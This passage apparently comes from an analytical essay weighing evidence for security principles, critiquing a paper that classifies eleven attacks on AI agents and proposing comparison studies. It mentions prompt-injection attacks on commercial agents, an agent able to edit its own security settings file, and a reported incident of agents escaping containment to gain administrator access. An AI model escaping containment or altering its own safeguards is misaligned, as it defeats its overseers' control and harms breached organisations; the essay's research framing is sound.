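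The survey also gives little support to the minister's claim that organisations requiring certificates from their suppliers experience fewer incidents through those suppliers. Of the surveyed organisations that used the scheme to manage supplier risk, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% hadn't and 57% couldn't tell.

### Eleven attacks on AI agents

There is much less evidence about deployed AI systems. Like Christodorescu and colleagues, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven attacks on commercial agents and other AI tools by the security principles they violated. The counts below come from its summary table and its written descriptions, which differ for three attacks.

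| Principle | Violations in the table | Violations in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Protecting the trusted parts from tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 | 1 |

For the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the paper's text lists least privilege because the app could contact any server at any time, but the table appears to leave it out. For an attack on the coding tool Cursor, the text includes complete mediation and tampering, which the table omits. For an attack on ChatGPT's Operator agent, the table includes human error, which the text omits. These differences don't change the general pattern, but they suggest that the coding of attacks depends on judgement. The paper doesn't mention independent coders or a measure of how well they agreed.

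The sample is narrow too. Ten of the eleven cases cite the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, and the paper lists that blog among its authors' affiliations. The paper calls the cases representative but doesn't explain how they were selected. It describes what the attacks made possible, not losses to particular victims. A specialist in prompt injection will naturally find and publish prompt injections, so the cases can't show how common other kinds of attack are.

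The coding is also retrospective. After an attack has succeeded, it's easy to identify access that the system didn't need or a check that would have helped. The paper argues that security principles are essential for agents, so its authors had a reason to look for violations. They could have reduced this problem by having the designs judged by people who didn't know which systems had been attacked.

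Cyber Essentials began with a similar analysis. Anne W recalls that a predecessor of the NCSC studied attacks on several large organisations and concluded that at least one of five controls would have stopped each attack. That was a sensible way to choose controls to try, but officials needed other evidence to tell whether organisations using them had fewer breaches.

Individual cases can still show how an attack works. An agent from the company Sourcegraph could edit the file that contained its own security settings, and an attacker could exploit this to run unauthorised commands. If the agent had been unable to change that file, this attack would have failed. An engineer can reach that conclusion without a comparison group.

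For other cases, such as the attack on Operator, the paper names a principle but no ready control. A violated principle therefore doesn't always mean that the developers failed to do something they could have done.

### What a comparison group would change

If 90% of systems that have never been breached also violate least privilege, finding the violation in breached systems is weak evidence that it contributes to breaches. The same applies to information flow. At a 90% base rate, eleven out of eleven cases would involve a violation about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31), even if violations had nothing to do with breaches.

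Least privilege shows the problem more clearly, because the paper's table lists it for only six of the eleven attacks, or about 55%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents suffer a breach, and that 55 of those 100 violate least privilege. Whether the violation seems dangerous then depends entirely on the other 900 agents:

| Unbreached agents that violate least privilege | Breach rate with the violation | Breach rate without it |
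|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 6% |
| 55% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% | 33% |

If 20% of agents violate least privilege, those agents have nearly four times the risk of a breach. If 55% do, the risk is the same for both groups. If 90% do, agents that violate the principle are breached less often than those that follow it. That would be strange, but it could happen if companies restricted only the agents that attackers targeted most. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives no base rate for violations, so its eleven cases are compatible with all three rows.

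Collecting more attack reports can't supply the missing number. A thousand more cases would make the percentage for breached systems more precise, but the other 900 agents in the example would still be unexamined.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the containment failed to meet the principles of complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege.

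Critics conclude that containment fails against sufficiently capable agents, while the paper attributes the failures to incomplete containment. It acknowledges that complete containment is difficult to build, especially if it depends on large, general-purpose services.

The incident fits both explanations. Nothing can disprove the paper's explanation if designers identify the gap only after an escape. One failure also doesn't show that every containment will fail, and nobody has published how many comparable environments successfully contained equally capable agents. OpenAI had also switched off some of the models' safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence about what happens when containment and model safeguards are both working.

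Independent reviewers could test the two explanations by checking several containments against the three principles before anyone puts agents inside. If capable agents escaped much less often from the containments that passed, incomplete construction would be the better explanation. The pessimists would have the stronger case if agents escaped about equally often from all the containments, or if escapes from those that passed became steadily more common with each new generation of models.

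### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be breach rates for comparable systems with and without a particular design. To calculate them, researchers need to know how many agents of each kind are in use, how long each has been running, how much untrusted material it reads and what it can do. They also need to define a breach the same way for both groups. Mandatory incident reports would provide the number of known breaches, but not the number of systems that avoided one.

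A company could run a fair comparison while introducing a new protection. For example, a company that provides the same support agent to several thousand businesses could give a random half of them credentials that expire after each task, and give the rest the same protection a year later. Random assignment would keep the more careful businesses from concentrating in one group, the problem that undermines the Cyber Essentials figures.

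Because breaches are rare, the groups would have to be large. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the breach rates in the two groups, the number of agents needed in each is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If a protection halves the yearly breach rate from 2% to 1%, a company needs to follow about 2,300 agents with the protection and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the protection has no effect. Few companies have that many comparable agents, so several would probably have to pool their results.

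Authorised test attacks on live systems would take far fewer agents. About 200 in each group would be enough if the attacks succeeded against 20% of ordinary agents and 10% of protected ones. The testers would have to adapt their attacks to each design, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues demonstrated, and the result would still depend on how well they imitated real attackers.

Existing records could provide a cheaper check on Cyber Essentials. In the survey by Pye Tait Consulting, 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, so not all of them chose the scheme because they were unusually careful. Researchers could compare these organisations' breaches before and after certification with those of similar suppliers whose contracts didn't require a certificate. The insurer could immediately publish the number of policies and claims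 in each group, by size and industry, to help.
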